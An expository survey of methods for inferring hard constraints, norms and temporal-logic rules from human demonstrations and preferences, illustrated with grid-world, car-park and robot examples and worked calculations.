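# Inferring human constraints and norms from examples as readable symbolic rules

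## Rules, rewards and examples: the basic ideas

Learning rules from examples is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes records of human behaviour, or human judgements about behaviour, and produces a rule that fits them. The rule may be a list of forbidden states, a logical formula or a short piece of code, all of which a person can read and a machine can execute.

Researchers infer rules from examples because people write rules slowly and get them wrong. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe this as a major bottleneck in formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets its requirements. The proof needs a precise written requirement, and often nobody has one. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, illustrate the difficulty of writing one with a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. This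 may be fine at low speed, but it is unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, or in bad weather. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but no single limit on it gives the right answer in both cases. A person who watches the recording can still say whether the drive was acceptable.

### A robot, some lava and a recharge tile

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) contains a small example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid, one tile at a time, and senses the colour of the tile it is on. Yellow tiles recharge the robot, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the robot off. The robot must reach a yellow tile and must never touch a red one. If it steps in water, it must then visit a brown tile before it recharges.

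A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of a problem like this. It consists of a set of states (here, which tile the robot is on), a set of actions (the four moves), the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a), which is a number attached to each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the robot got there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory ξ is any sequence of states and actions, whoever or whatever produced it, and a demonstration is a trajectory recorded from someone doing the task acceptably. The total reward of a trajectory is

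R(ξ) = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

where the discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose each step subtracts half a point, reaching a yellow tile earns 12 points and ends the run, and γ is 1. A yellow tile lies four steps east, with one lava tile in the way. Walking straight over the lava earns 12 − 2 = 10 points, while walking around it takes six steps and earns 12 − 3 = 9. A robot that maximises this reward walks over the lava, because the reward includes no penalty for lava.

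The water rule is difficult for a different reason. Whether the robot may stand on a yellow tile depends on where it has been, and a reward based only on the current tile cannot capture this. The usual fix is to add the relevant history to the state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it ever recharged while wet. Two bits are manageable, but each extra bit can double the number of states, and a learner that does not yet know which part of the past matters would have to track all of it.

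### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy that achieves a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses demonstrations to infer the reward that the demonstrator appears to be pursuing. Without further assumptions, many rewards fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every trajectory optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

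Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to choose that much later work builds on. They describe a path by counts of its features, which on the grid would be steps taken, lava tiles crossed and yellow tiles reached, and they take the reward to be a weighted sum of those counts. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average counts in the demonstrations. They pick the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference among paths beyond what the counts require. For an environment where every action has a certain outcome, the result is

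P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and probability rises exponentially with reward. Where chance affects the outcome of actions, this form is only an approximation.

The parameter β describes how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. It is absent from the original paper but appears in later versions, such as the one in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019). Behaviour is random at β = 0, and the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser as β grows without limit. If the routes worth 10 and 9 were the only two, the better one would have a probability of 73 per cent at β = 1 and more than 99 per cent at β = 5. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the two cannot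 be distinguished using demonstrations alone, and Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the scale of the reward.

Learning then means adjusting the weights until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. The direction of each adjustment is given by the feature count in the demonstrations minus the count that the current model predicts. If the demonstrators cross less lava than the model predicts, the weight on lava goes down. Ziebart and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, their model's most probable route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. Because the reward was a weighted sum, they could also work out how many extra seconds of driving the drivers seemed willing to accept to avoid a turn or a mile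 of local road.

That readability goes when the reward becomes a neural reward model, a neural network that takes in behaviour and puts out a score. Training on demonstrations can follow the same logic as before, with the network's parameters in place of the handful of weights. Training on preferences needs a person only to look at two trajectories and say which is better. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is

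P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = exp(β R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β R(ξ₁)) + exp(β R(ξ₂))]

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only the two compared trajectories in the denominator, instead of all possible trajectories. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalize this connection in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced, and a comparison as a choice between the two shown.

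*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the resulting loop. A policy acts in the environment, people compare pairs of short segments of its behavior, and supervised learning fits the reward network to their answers, while the policy trains on the network's latest scores. Developers of language models use the same idea on pairs of written answers, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls learning from such feedback a crucial tool for building the latest systems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that comparisons supervise only differences in reward. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged, so a raw score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

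### Penalties and prohibitions

All the rewards so far express trade-offs, whereas a constraint is a condition that behaviour must not violate, however much reward a violation would bring. Scobee and Sastry define a constraint as a set of forbidden state-action pairs and enforce it by deleting those actions from the MDP. In the maximum-entropy formula, a constraint multiplies the weight of a violating trajectory by zero, while a penalty of p points multiplies it by exp(−βp), which may be tiny but is never zero.

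Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where the difference between a penalty and a prohibition matters, and it can be adapted to the robot's grid. The route through the lava is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and the demonstrators always take the detour. A learner could conclude that lava is forbidden, or equally that it carries a penalty of 1.5 points, which reduces the value of the lava route to 8.5. Both conclusions reproduce the demonstrations. If the lava then spreads by one tile on each side, the detour takes eight steps and earns only 8. A robot that had learned the penalty would now go through the lava, while one that had learned the prohibition would still walk round it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found a failure of this sort in a reward learned from actual demonstrations, after a small change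 to the map.

A designer who knows the largest reward a violation could ever bring can prevent violations by setting a larger penalty. The demonstrations don't reveal that reward, because if the demonstrator optimises perfectly, any penalty above 1 point fits them equally well. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also notes that in general no finite penalty weight is sure to enforce a constraint exactly, and that very large weights can make the numerical problem badly behaved.

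Sometimes no penalty weight gives the same answer as a fixed limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty of c for each unit of sin x never gives this answer. Any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which obeys the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. They add that a stated limit helps accountability because an outsider can check it, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning.

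Prohibitions are not always better than penalties. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for soft preferences. And if every route to a yellow tile crosses lava, a prohibition leaves the robot with no permitted route, whereas with a penalty it would take the route with the least lava. Some papers use an intermediate notion, the soft constraint. Liu and colleagues define it as a limit on average cost, which some trajectories may exceed if others stay below it. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) treats it as a cost to minimise, which is the same as a penalty.

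A norm is a prohibition or obligation that members of a group expect one another to follow. An example from Scobee and Sastry shows how a norm differs from other limits. A general model of cars might allow speeds of 500 km/h and accelerations of 12 m/s². Recordings of one car on one road never show it going above 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, or accelerating above 4 m/s², because of the engine. In both cases the data lack behavior that the model allows, and their method treats both limits as constraints. Only the speed limit is a norm, because the driver could break it and other people expect the driver not to.

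A specification is a yes-or-no condition on a whole trajectory. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define it as the set of trajectories that satisfy the condition. "Never touch lava" is a specification. "Reach a yellow tile" is also one, although it forbids no particular step, and so is the drying rule, which no list of forbidden tiles can express.

### What makes a rule symbolic

A symbolic rule is a constraint, norm or reward written in a language whose syntax and meaning are fixed in advance. Its smallest parts are predicates, which are basic yes-or-no properties such as "on a red tile". Operators join predicates into larger rules, whose meaning follows from the meanings of their parts. Linear temporal logic, the language that Neider and Roy survey, starts from "not", "or", "next" and "until", and builds "always" and "eventually" out of them. In a version whose operators refer to the past,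 the drying rule is that, at every moment, if the robot is on yellow and has ever been on blue, then it has not been on blue since it was last on brown. Anyone can check by hand that the path blue, brown, yellow satisfies this rule and that brown, blue, yellow breaks it, because the robot dried off before it stepped on blue.

A symbolic rule can still be poor or hard to read. Neider and Roy point out that one can always write a formula that lists the differences between the accepted and rejected examples one by one. Such a formula fits the examples perfectly, but it is very long and captures no pattern. Researchers throughout this field therefore prefer short rules.

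Researchers infer symbolic rules from examples in three main ways. Constraint inference usually assumes the reward is known and looks for the forbidden states or actions that explain why demonstrators did not collect more of it. Work on logical rewards treats a formula, or an equivalent machine with a few memory states, as the reward and looks for the formula that makes the demonstrations most probable. Program synthesis automatically searches for code that fits the examples.

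### What each kind of example reveals

Demonstrations show what is allowed but not what is forbidden. Neider and Roy observe that when all the examples are acceptable, the smallest formula that fits them is "true", which accepts everything. A rule that forbids every step nobody demonstrated also fits. The reward helps to choose between such rules, since a demonstrator who takes six steps where four would do has accepted a lower reward, presumably because the shorter route is forbidden. In one experiment in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), treating routes with higher rewards that nobody took as unsafe cut the number of constraints consistent with four demonstrations from 256 to 3.

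A labelled violation removes every rule that would have accepted it, including "true", which accepts everything. But the label usually covers a whole trajectory and does not show which step broke the rule. Low and colleagues explain that if a person accepts the first 20 steps of a run but rejects the first 40, the labels show only that the violation happened somewhere from step 21 to step 40. Violations can also be dangerous to collect, because with self-driving cars or medical devices someone might have to get hurt to produce one.

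Preferences rank trajectories. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. A person who prefers the route round the rug to the route over it reveals something about the rug but nothing about the destination, because both routes end there. A demonstration reveals something about both, because the person could have gone somewhere else. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared how far each kind of feedback narrows the range of possible rewards. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed it most. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed it most, because they can rank all the trajectories. But even a complete ranking doesn't show which trajectories are unacceptable. Someone who compares two routes that both cross the lava can still prefer the shorter one,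 and that answer doesn't reveal that both were unacceptable.

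## Inferring hard constraints from rewards the demonstrator passed up

Suppose three routes lead from a car park to an office. Crossing the lawn takes two minutes, the path takes four and the road round the back takes five. Five people arrive and all of them take the path even though the lawn is quicker, so there may be a rule against walking on the grass.

Constraint inference turns this guess into a calculation. It uses a reward, which here is minus the number of minutes, and a model of which routes are physically possible. The inferred constraints depend on how reliably the demonstrators maximise reward, and two early methods treat this differently.

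### Every better trajectory must break a rule

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay assume the demonstrator always finds the permitted trajectory that scores best on the task's objective. Any better-scoring trajectory between the same two points must then break some rule. The learner knows some of the rules, such as how sharply a car can turn, so a better-scoring trajectory that obeys all of those must break the unknown one.

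The method collects higher-reward trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one such trajectory, changes it by a random distance in a random direction while staying within the set of higher-reward trajectories, and repeats. It then divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is off limits and 0 otherwise. The values must add up to 0 along each demonstration and to at least 1 along each higher-reward trajectory. An integer program, which is a search over whole-number variables, finds values that meet these conditions.

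A shortcut through 20 cells, like a labelled violation, does not show which step broke the rule. The method narrows this down by holding most of a demonstration fixed and changing a short piece. If moving a single point lowers the cost, the moved point must be what breaks the rule. To find which cells are certainly off limits, the method assumes one cell at a time is safe and reruns the integer program. If there is no solution, every map that fits the data marks that cell as off limits.

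Even so, most of a forbidden region stays unproved. To prove that one cell is off limits, the learner needs a higher-reward trajectory that enters that cell and no other cell still in doubt, and a vehicle can't reach the middle of a region without crossing its edge. Chou and colleagues prove that a learner can be sure a state is forbidden only if it lies within one time step's travel of the boundary. Long straight walls are harder still, because when the demonstrator is minimizing path length, no shorter path clips just one cell of the wall, so the cells along it remain in doubt.

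*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) extends the sampling to systems whose equations of motion the learner does not have in closed form. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) points out that infinitely many constraints can fit the same demonstrations, even when the learner knows the constraint's general form and only has to fill in its parameters. This ambiguity is hard to remove, but one remedy is to ask for more useful demonstrations. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) tracks which constraints are still plausible and picks the start and goal points for the next demonstration to reduce that uncertainty.

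### The most likely rule

Scobee and Sastry object that this approach yields a set of possible constraints but no principled way to rank them. To rank them, they replace the assumption of a perfect demonstrator with the maximum-entropy model, in which lower-reward trajectories are less likely but still possible.

Take a constraint C and N independent demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_N. If any demonstration breaks C, the probability of the data under C is zero. Otherwise it is

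P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the trajectories that C still permits. (The scale of the reward absorbs β here.) The top of the fraction is the same for every constraint, because the rewards and the demonstrations are fixed. The constraint affects only Z(C), and the smaller this sum, the likelier the demonstrations. If p(C) is the probability, before anyone adds a rule, of all the trajectories that C would remove, then Z(C) = Z × (1 − p(C)), so adding C multiplies the probability of the demonstrations by

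1 / (1 − p(C))ᴺ

The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration. If all constraints are equally probable beforehand, it is also the most probable constraint given the demonstrations, by Bayes' rule.

In the car park, the rewards are −2 for the lawn, −4 for the path and −5 for the road. Their exponentials are about 0.135, 0.018 and 0.007, which add up to 0.160, so the path has a probability of 0.018/0.160, or 11 per cent. Banning the lawn removes 84 per cent of the original probability and raises the path's probability to 73 per cent.

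| Rule | Lawn | Path | Road | Likelihood of five path-takers, relative to no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Keep off the lawn | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 10,800 |
| Keep off the lawn and the road | 0 | 1 | 0 | about 51,500 |

Banning the lawn makes the five walks roughly 10,800 times more likely, which is strong evidence for the ban if the model is right. But banning the road as well makes them nearly five times more likely still, even though the road is the slowest route and that is enough to explain why all five people avoided it. Scobee and Sastry note that if the learner may choose any set of state-action pairs, likelihood alone always favours forbidding every pair missing from the demonstrations.

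### Adding one prohibition at a time

They consider three ways to prevent this. One is to choose only from a prepared library of plausible constraints. Another is to penalise large sets of constraints, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features. The third, which they choose, is a greedy search that adds one constraint at a time. Each constraint may apply to a state, an action or a feature of the environment.

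In each round, the algorithm calculates the proportion of trajectories that would touch each candidate at least once under the rules found so far. Ziebart and colleagues' procedure counts visits, so it must be changed to count a trajectory only once even if it crosses a tile three times. The algorithm then discards candidates that any demonstration touched and adds the remaining one with the highest proportion to the list of rules. It recalculates the proportions after each addition because closing one shortcut shifts the predicted trajectories to the next.

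This resembles the classic maximum coverage problem, and a similar guarantee applies. After two rounds, the list removes at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best possible pair of constraints would remove. After three rounds, it removes at least 70 per cent of what the best three would, and the guarantee never falls below 63 per cent. The guarantee only covers how much probability the list removes, so false constraints count towards it as much as true ones.

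The stopping rule keeps the list short. The algorithm measures the mismatch between predicted and demonstrated behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree, and stops once the best new constraint reduces it by less than a set threshold. In the car park, where everyone took the path, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the path's predicted probability. It starts at 2.17, drops to 0.31 after the ban on the lawn, and reaches 0 after the ban on the road. The search would therefore stop after the lawn with a threshold of 0.5, but would go on to ban the road with a threshold of 0.1, the value that Scobee and Sastry use in their main experiments.

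The right threshold also depends on the number of demonstrations. If the road were open, five walkers would all choose the path about one time in five, so their choice is no evidence that the road is closed. Fifty walkers would all choose it less than once in a million times, so if they did, there would be good reason to suspect the road is closed. The drop in divergence is 0.31 in both cases. Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but for the same reason it can't show whether the walkers avoided the road by chance.

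In their simulated test, an agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to another, moving in eight directions and trying to keep the distance short. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered prohibitions on a feature, an action and some states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right along the bottom of the grid would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. The algorithm inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With under ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions matched the data closely even though many of the constraints it inferred were false.

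The researchers also tested the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked across a room to a fixed goal with an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers mapped their tracks onto one-foot-square tiles. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space before the obstacle was there. The algorithm correctly found an obstacle in the middle of the room. It left out some of the tiles the obstacle covered, because the ones it listed already made the others unlikely to be visited, and it wrongly included three free tiles. A lower threshold might have captured the whole obstacle, but it risked adding more false tiles. Because the output is a list of tiles, anyone who can see the room can find the three mistakes and delete them.

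### When nobody knows the reward

This inference depends on knowing what the demonstrators wanted. If the grass is wet and people dislike wet shoes, crossing the lawn may be worth −6 to them. They would then take the path with a probability of 67 per cent even without a rule, so no rule is needed to explain the five walks. Scobee and Sastry's recordings from the empty room are a good way round this problem, but they require a time or place where the rule did not yet apply.

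Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, infer constraints without using the reward. They describe each demonstrator by average feature counts and assume that each unknown rule caps some weighted sum of those averages. Suppose one safe driver averages 2 seconds per trip speeding and 6 seconds too close to another car, while another safe driver averages 4 seconds on each. A driver who averages 3 and 5 is halfway between them, so any weighted sum for this driver is also halfway between theirs and can't exceed a cap that both of them respect. The same holds for every other mixture of the demonstrators' averages. The method permits all of these mixtures, which together are called the convex hull, and forbids everything else.

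Every policy inside the hull is provably safe if the demonstrators were safe, even if they drove inefficiently, and no larger region can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. In simulated 10-by-10 grids, where rules limited how often an agent could visit ten of the cells, the method stayed within the limits even when the goals changed or the agent's moves became more predictable. Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning broke the limits, including one that knew the demonstrators' true rewards and only had to learn a shared penalty. In a driving simulator, the inferred rules still kept the driving safe when the surrounding drivers changed from defensive to aggressive.

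The drawback is that the method is cautious. It makes no use of better routes that nobody took, so it can't tell a dangerous manoeuvre from one that no demonstrator happened to need. In the driving simulator it needed about 200 demonstrations to get high rewards, and when the planner found nothing it was allowed to do, the car stopped before the junction. The method produces linear inequalities over named features. A person can read these if there are only a few, but their number may not match the number of real rules.

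Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, also infer constraints from the better routes that demonstrators passed up, but they estimate the rewards along with the rule. Their algorithm estimates which of several groups each demonstrator belongs to, fits a reward to each group, adds forbidden tiles one by one as Scobee and Sastry do, and repeats these steps. They tested it on small grids with simulated walkers. Half the walkers liked grass and half liked rocks, while water was off limits to all of them. On a 5-by-5 grid the mean squared error was 0.027, or less than one wrong tile in 25. An older likelihood method that takes the reward as given scored 0.25, or about six wrong tiles.

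Separating the groups seems to have contributed little to this. When the algorithm assumed only one group, the error rose from 0.023 to 0.027, much less than the variation between runs. Even with the correct number of groups, which the user has to supply, about 13 per cent of the inferred prohibitions were false. According to the paper, false prohibitions arise at tiles that neither kind of walker had any reason to visit, and a low threshold will make the algorithm treat a tile that people merely dislike as a wall, which is the wet-grass problem again.

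### Mistakes and bad luck

Demonstrators also make mistakes, and taking a needlessly long route is one of the less damaging ones. The maximum-entropy model already allows for it, and Chou and colleagues handle it by treating small savings in cost as weaker evidence that a trajectory is unsafe. They recorded people steering a simulated car round an obstacle and between trees. They treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe if its cost was less than 90 per cent of the human's. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the probability that it was unsafe fell steadily from one to zero. The method still found a usable map, but with the largest error of any of their experiments.

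Breaking the rule is much more damaging. If a sixth person cuts across the lawn, the data have zero probability under a ban on the lawn, so the algorithm will never propose the ban, however many others keep off the grass. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this and leave it to future work. The newer methods still have the problem. Lindner and colleagues need safe demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues consider only tiles that no demonstrator entered. This is a serious weakness for learning norms, since people sometimes break them.

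Sometimes a person enters a forbidden state by accident, because the ground is slippery or the wind is strong. The formula for P(ξ) goes wrong here, because it favours trajectories with high rewards even when the reward came from luck. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, replace it with a version in which the demonstrator chooses each action knowing only what has happened so far. The value of an action a in state s is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to:

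Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The sum runs over the permitted actions, and the demonstrator picks action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The best constraint is now the one that lowers V at the starting state the most without ruling out any demonstration. When the environment is deterministic, this gives the same answer as before.

They also soften the prohibition itself with a chance constraint, which forbids any action whose probability of leading to a given state is above a limit ψ. A limit of 0 makes the ban absolute, and a limit of 1 removes it. The algorithm chooses the lowest limit that fits the data, which is normally the largest risk that any demonstrator took. "Never step where there is more than a 5 per cent chance of slipping into the water" is still a rule that people can read and argue about, and it shows how much risk the demonstrators accept.

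The experiment used 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where one move in ten went in a random wrong direction. The risk limit was 0.25 for every tile. Demonstrators could therefore walk beside a forbidden tile, since the chance of slipping onto it was about 1.4 per cent, but could not aim for it. The first five constraints the algorithm found were correct. The sixth was wrong, and lay just outside the area the demonstrators had covered. Because the limit was fixed in advance, the experiment did not test how well the method estimates people's tolerance for risk.

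Physics can also make the learned rule differ from the true one. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car among trees, where the true rule is not to hit a tree. A good driver also avoids any situation where hitting a tree has become unavoidable, such as driving at one too fast to stop. Avoiding the trees and avoiding these situations therefore produce exactly the same demonstrations. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, constraint learning recovers the whole set of these situations, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube.

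That set depends on the car. A rule learned from a car with poor brakes would keep a car with good brakes further from the trees than necessary, while a rule learned from a car with good brakes would let a car with poor brakes get into positions from which it couldn't stop in time. So readers can misunderstand even a readable list of forbidden states if they assume it shows only where the trees are.

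### Neural constraints

Listing forbidden states works for a grid with 81 tiles. It does not work for a robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous measurements, because there are too many states to consider one by one. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list with a neural network ζ that takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps, and it replaces the yes-or-no test in the maximum-entropy formula:

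P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) × ζ(s₁, a₁) × ζ(s₂, a₂) × … / Z

Training alternates between two steps. First, a policy learns to maximize reward within what the network currently permits. The network then learns to give higher scores along the demonstrations and lower scores along the policy's own trajectories. Scores therefore fall where the policy has found a rewarding shortcut that the demonstrators never use, by the same reasoning as in the lawn example. An extra term in the training objective pulls all scores towards 1 to discourage the network from forbidding more than necessary.

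This made much larger problems possible. One simulated robot, the four-legged Ant, has 113 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions. It earned reward for moving away from its starting point, and the hidden rule was that its horizontal position x must not drop below −3. The trained robots did as well as the demonstrator. The learned constraint was then transferred to two other robots, a simple point-shaped robot and an Ant with two disabled legs. For the point-shaped robot, the network was first retrained on position alone, because the rest of Ant's state is specific to Ant. Both robots reached the demonstrator's level. Constraints from two simpler training methods also prevented violations on these robots, but they blocked so much else that the robots earned less reward than ones trained with no constraint.

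The whole true rule was "x ≥ −3". A person could have read that, checked it against a floor plan and noticed if the number was wrong. To check the network that replaced it, someone has to try out states and look at the scores. They can map the scores when the only input is a position, but not when the input has 113 dimensions. On small problems, the network has few advantages to offset this. In a comparison on the 5-by-5 grid by Shah and colleagues, it had an error of 0.36, worse than either method that produces a list, and took 8.9 seconds, compared with 0.7 for Shah and colleagues' method.

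Multiplying the scores also gives long trajectories low scores even when every step scores well. A hundred steps that each score 0.99 give a trajectory a score of only 0.37. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that a single unfamiliar step can give a whole trajectory a low score, which makes the robot too cautious. They also argue that a large enough reward can outweigh a score of around 0.5 and lead the robot into states that may be unsafe. Their method judges each step separately. It estimates the long-term value of every action and caps the value of actions in unfamiliar states at the value of the nearest demonstrated step. The robot can then learn to return to familiar states. But the method never works out what the constraint is, so it produces no rule, symbolic or neural, that anyone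 could inspect.

### Learning without unsafe data

Neural methods also have a more practical problem. The policy has to try shortcuts to find out which ones earn more reward, and some are dangerous. Methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings avoid this, but the leading one, ICSDICE, needs extra recordings of behaviour that may break the rule.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the shortcuts with a learned model instead. They train the model on the demonstrations to predict how the robot moves. They then take a short stretch of a demonstration, change the actions slightly at random, and predict what would have happened. If the altered version would have earned more reward than the original, including an estimate of the reward still to come, they treat it as a violation and train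 the constraint network to reject it. They prove that such a version must break the constraint somewhere if the demonstrator was optimal and the predictions are exact. Neither condition holds completely in practice, so they use this result as a guide.

They combine this with a second source of evidence, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are the standard equations for the best choice under constraints. If a small change would increase the reward and the demonstrator did not make it, a constraint must have prevented it. The equations express this as a balance between the reward, which favors the change, and the constraint, which opposes it. For example, a car that follows a wide curve when a straighter line would be faster is probably following the boundary of a constraint.

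In four simulated mazes, the regions that the method marked as forbidden overlapped with the true ones by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, the method broke the hidden rules 35 to 97 per cent less often than ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE had 200,000 extra recorded steps that might include violations. Violations fell from 88 to 3 per thousand steps on one Ant robot, and from 82 to 15 on another, which also earned more reward. On three of the five robots, however, the extra safety reduced the reward somewhat. The method also needs to know the reward, and 15 violations per thousand steps is still far too many for a rule that is supposed to prohibit them.

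Zhang and colleagues ran another version in which the rule stays readable. They told the learner the form of the rule, for example that x must stay above some number θ, and it inferred θ from a single demonstration. It found the exact value, 64, for a simulated quadcopter, and −2.98 for a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, whose true limit was −3. For an Ant robot it found −2.05 instead of −3, which would rule out a strip of floor that is allowed. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fit the KKT conditions less well. Anyone who knows the true limit can spot the mistake and correct the number by hand. However, this version requires someone to know the form of the rule in advance.

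## Rules about order and history as logical rewards

The rule "dry off before recharging" depends on the order of events, unlike any of the constraints in the previous section. On the robot's grid, a yellow tile is the goal when the robot is dry but forbidden when the robot is wet, so a learner has to infer a rule about the whole path.

### Why a number for each colour is not enough

Suppose a reward gives each colour a number. The path blue, brown, yellow obeys the drying rule, and the path brown, blue, yellow breaks it. Both contain the same three tiles, so without discounting they earn the same total. With discounting, earlier tiles count for more, so the acceptable path earns more only if blue has a higher number than brown. But then blue, blue, yellow, which breaks the rule, earns more than brown, brown, yellow, which obeys it, so no choice of numbers ranks all four paths correctly.

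*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one example with two states and two actions, acceptable behaviour uses each action in exactly one of the states. Two policies do this. Any Markov reward that makes both of them optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat a single action also become optimal.

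On one fixed map, a separate reward for each tile may still steer the robot along an acceptable route. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward whenever one exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. If someone moves the water, the tile rewards may have to change even though the drying rule stays the same.

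### Always, eventually, until and since

Temporal logic can state the rule directly. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in the 1970s to specify what programs should do over time, according to *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2024). Its formulas are true or false at each moment of a sequence.

| Formula | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|
| next a | a is true one step later |
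| eventually a | a is true now or at some later step |
| always a | a is true now and at every later step |
| a until b | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that |
| once a | a is true now or was true at some earlier step |
| historically a | a is true now and was true at every earlier step |
| a since b | b is true now or was true earlier, and a has been true at every step after that |

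The last three look backwards and mirror the three above them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use them to write the robot's three rules, and the formulas apply at the end of the run:

historically (not red)

once yellow

historically ((yellow and once blue) implies (not blue since brown))

The drying rule can also be written in terms of future steps, but this version is easy to get wrong. The formula "always (blue implies (not yellow until brown))" is too strict because "until" requires the robot to reach a brown tile eventually. A robot that gets wet and then never reaches brown or yellow would violate the formula despite doing nothing wrong. The correct version requires that after blue, there is either no yellow until brown or no yellow ever again. Anyone who checks an inferred formula has to know details like this.

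Backward-looking operators do not increase what formulas can express. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) notes that an algorithm by Gabbay turns any formula that uses them into one that does not. They are useful in practice because a purely backward-looking formula translates directly into a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each input, as *A General Automata Model for First-Order Temporal Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) shows.

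### From a formula to a machine with memory

An automaton has a finite set of memory states, a starting state, a table giving the next state for each input, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a sequence if it ends in one of these. The drying rule needs three states:

| Current state | Blue | Brown | Yellow | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start, accepting) | Wet | Dry | Dry | Dry |
| Wet (accepting) | Wet | Dry | Broken | Wet |
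| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The automaton accepts the sequence blue, brown, yellow because it goes from dry to wet, back to dry, and stays dry. Given brown, blue, yellow, it stays dry, becomes wet, and then breaks. The two bits of memory allow four combinations, but three states are enough because once the robot has recharged while wet, it no longer matters whether it is still wet.

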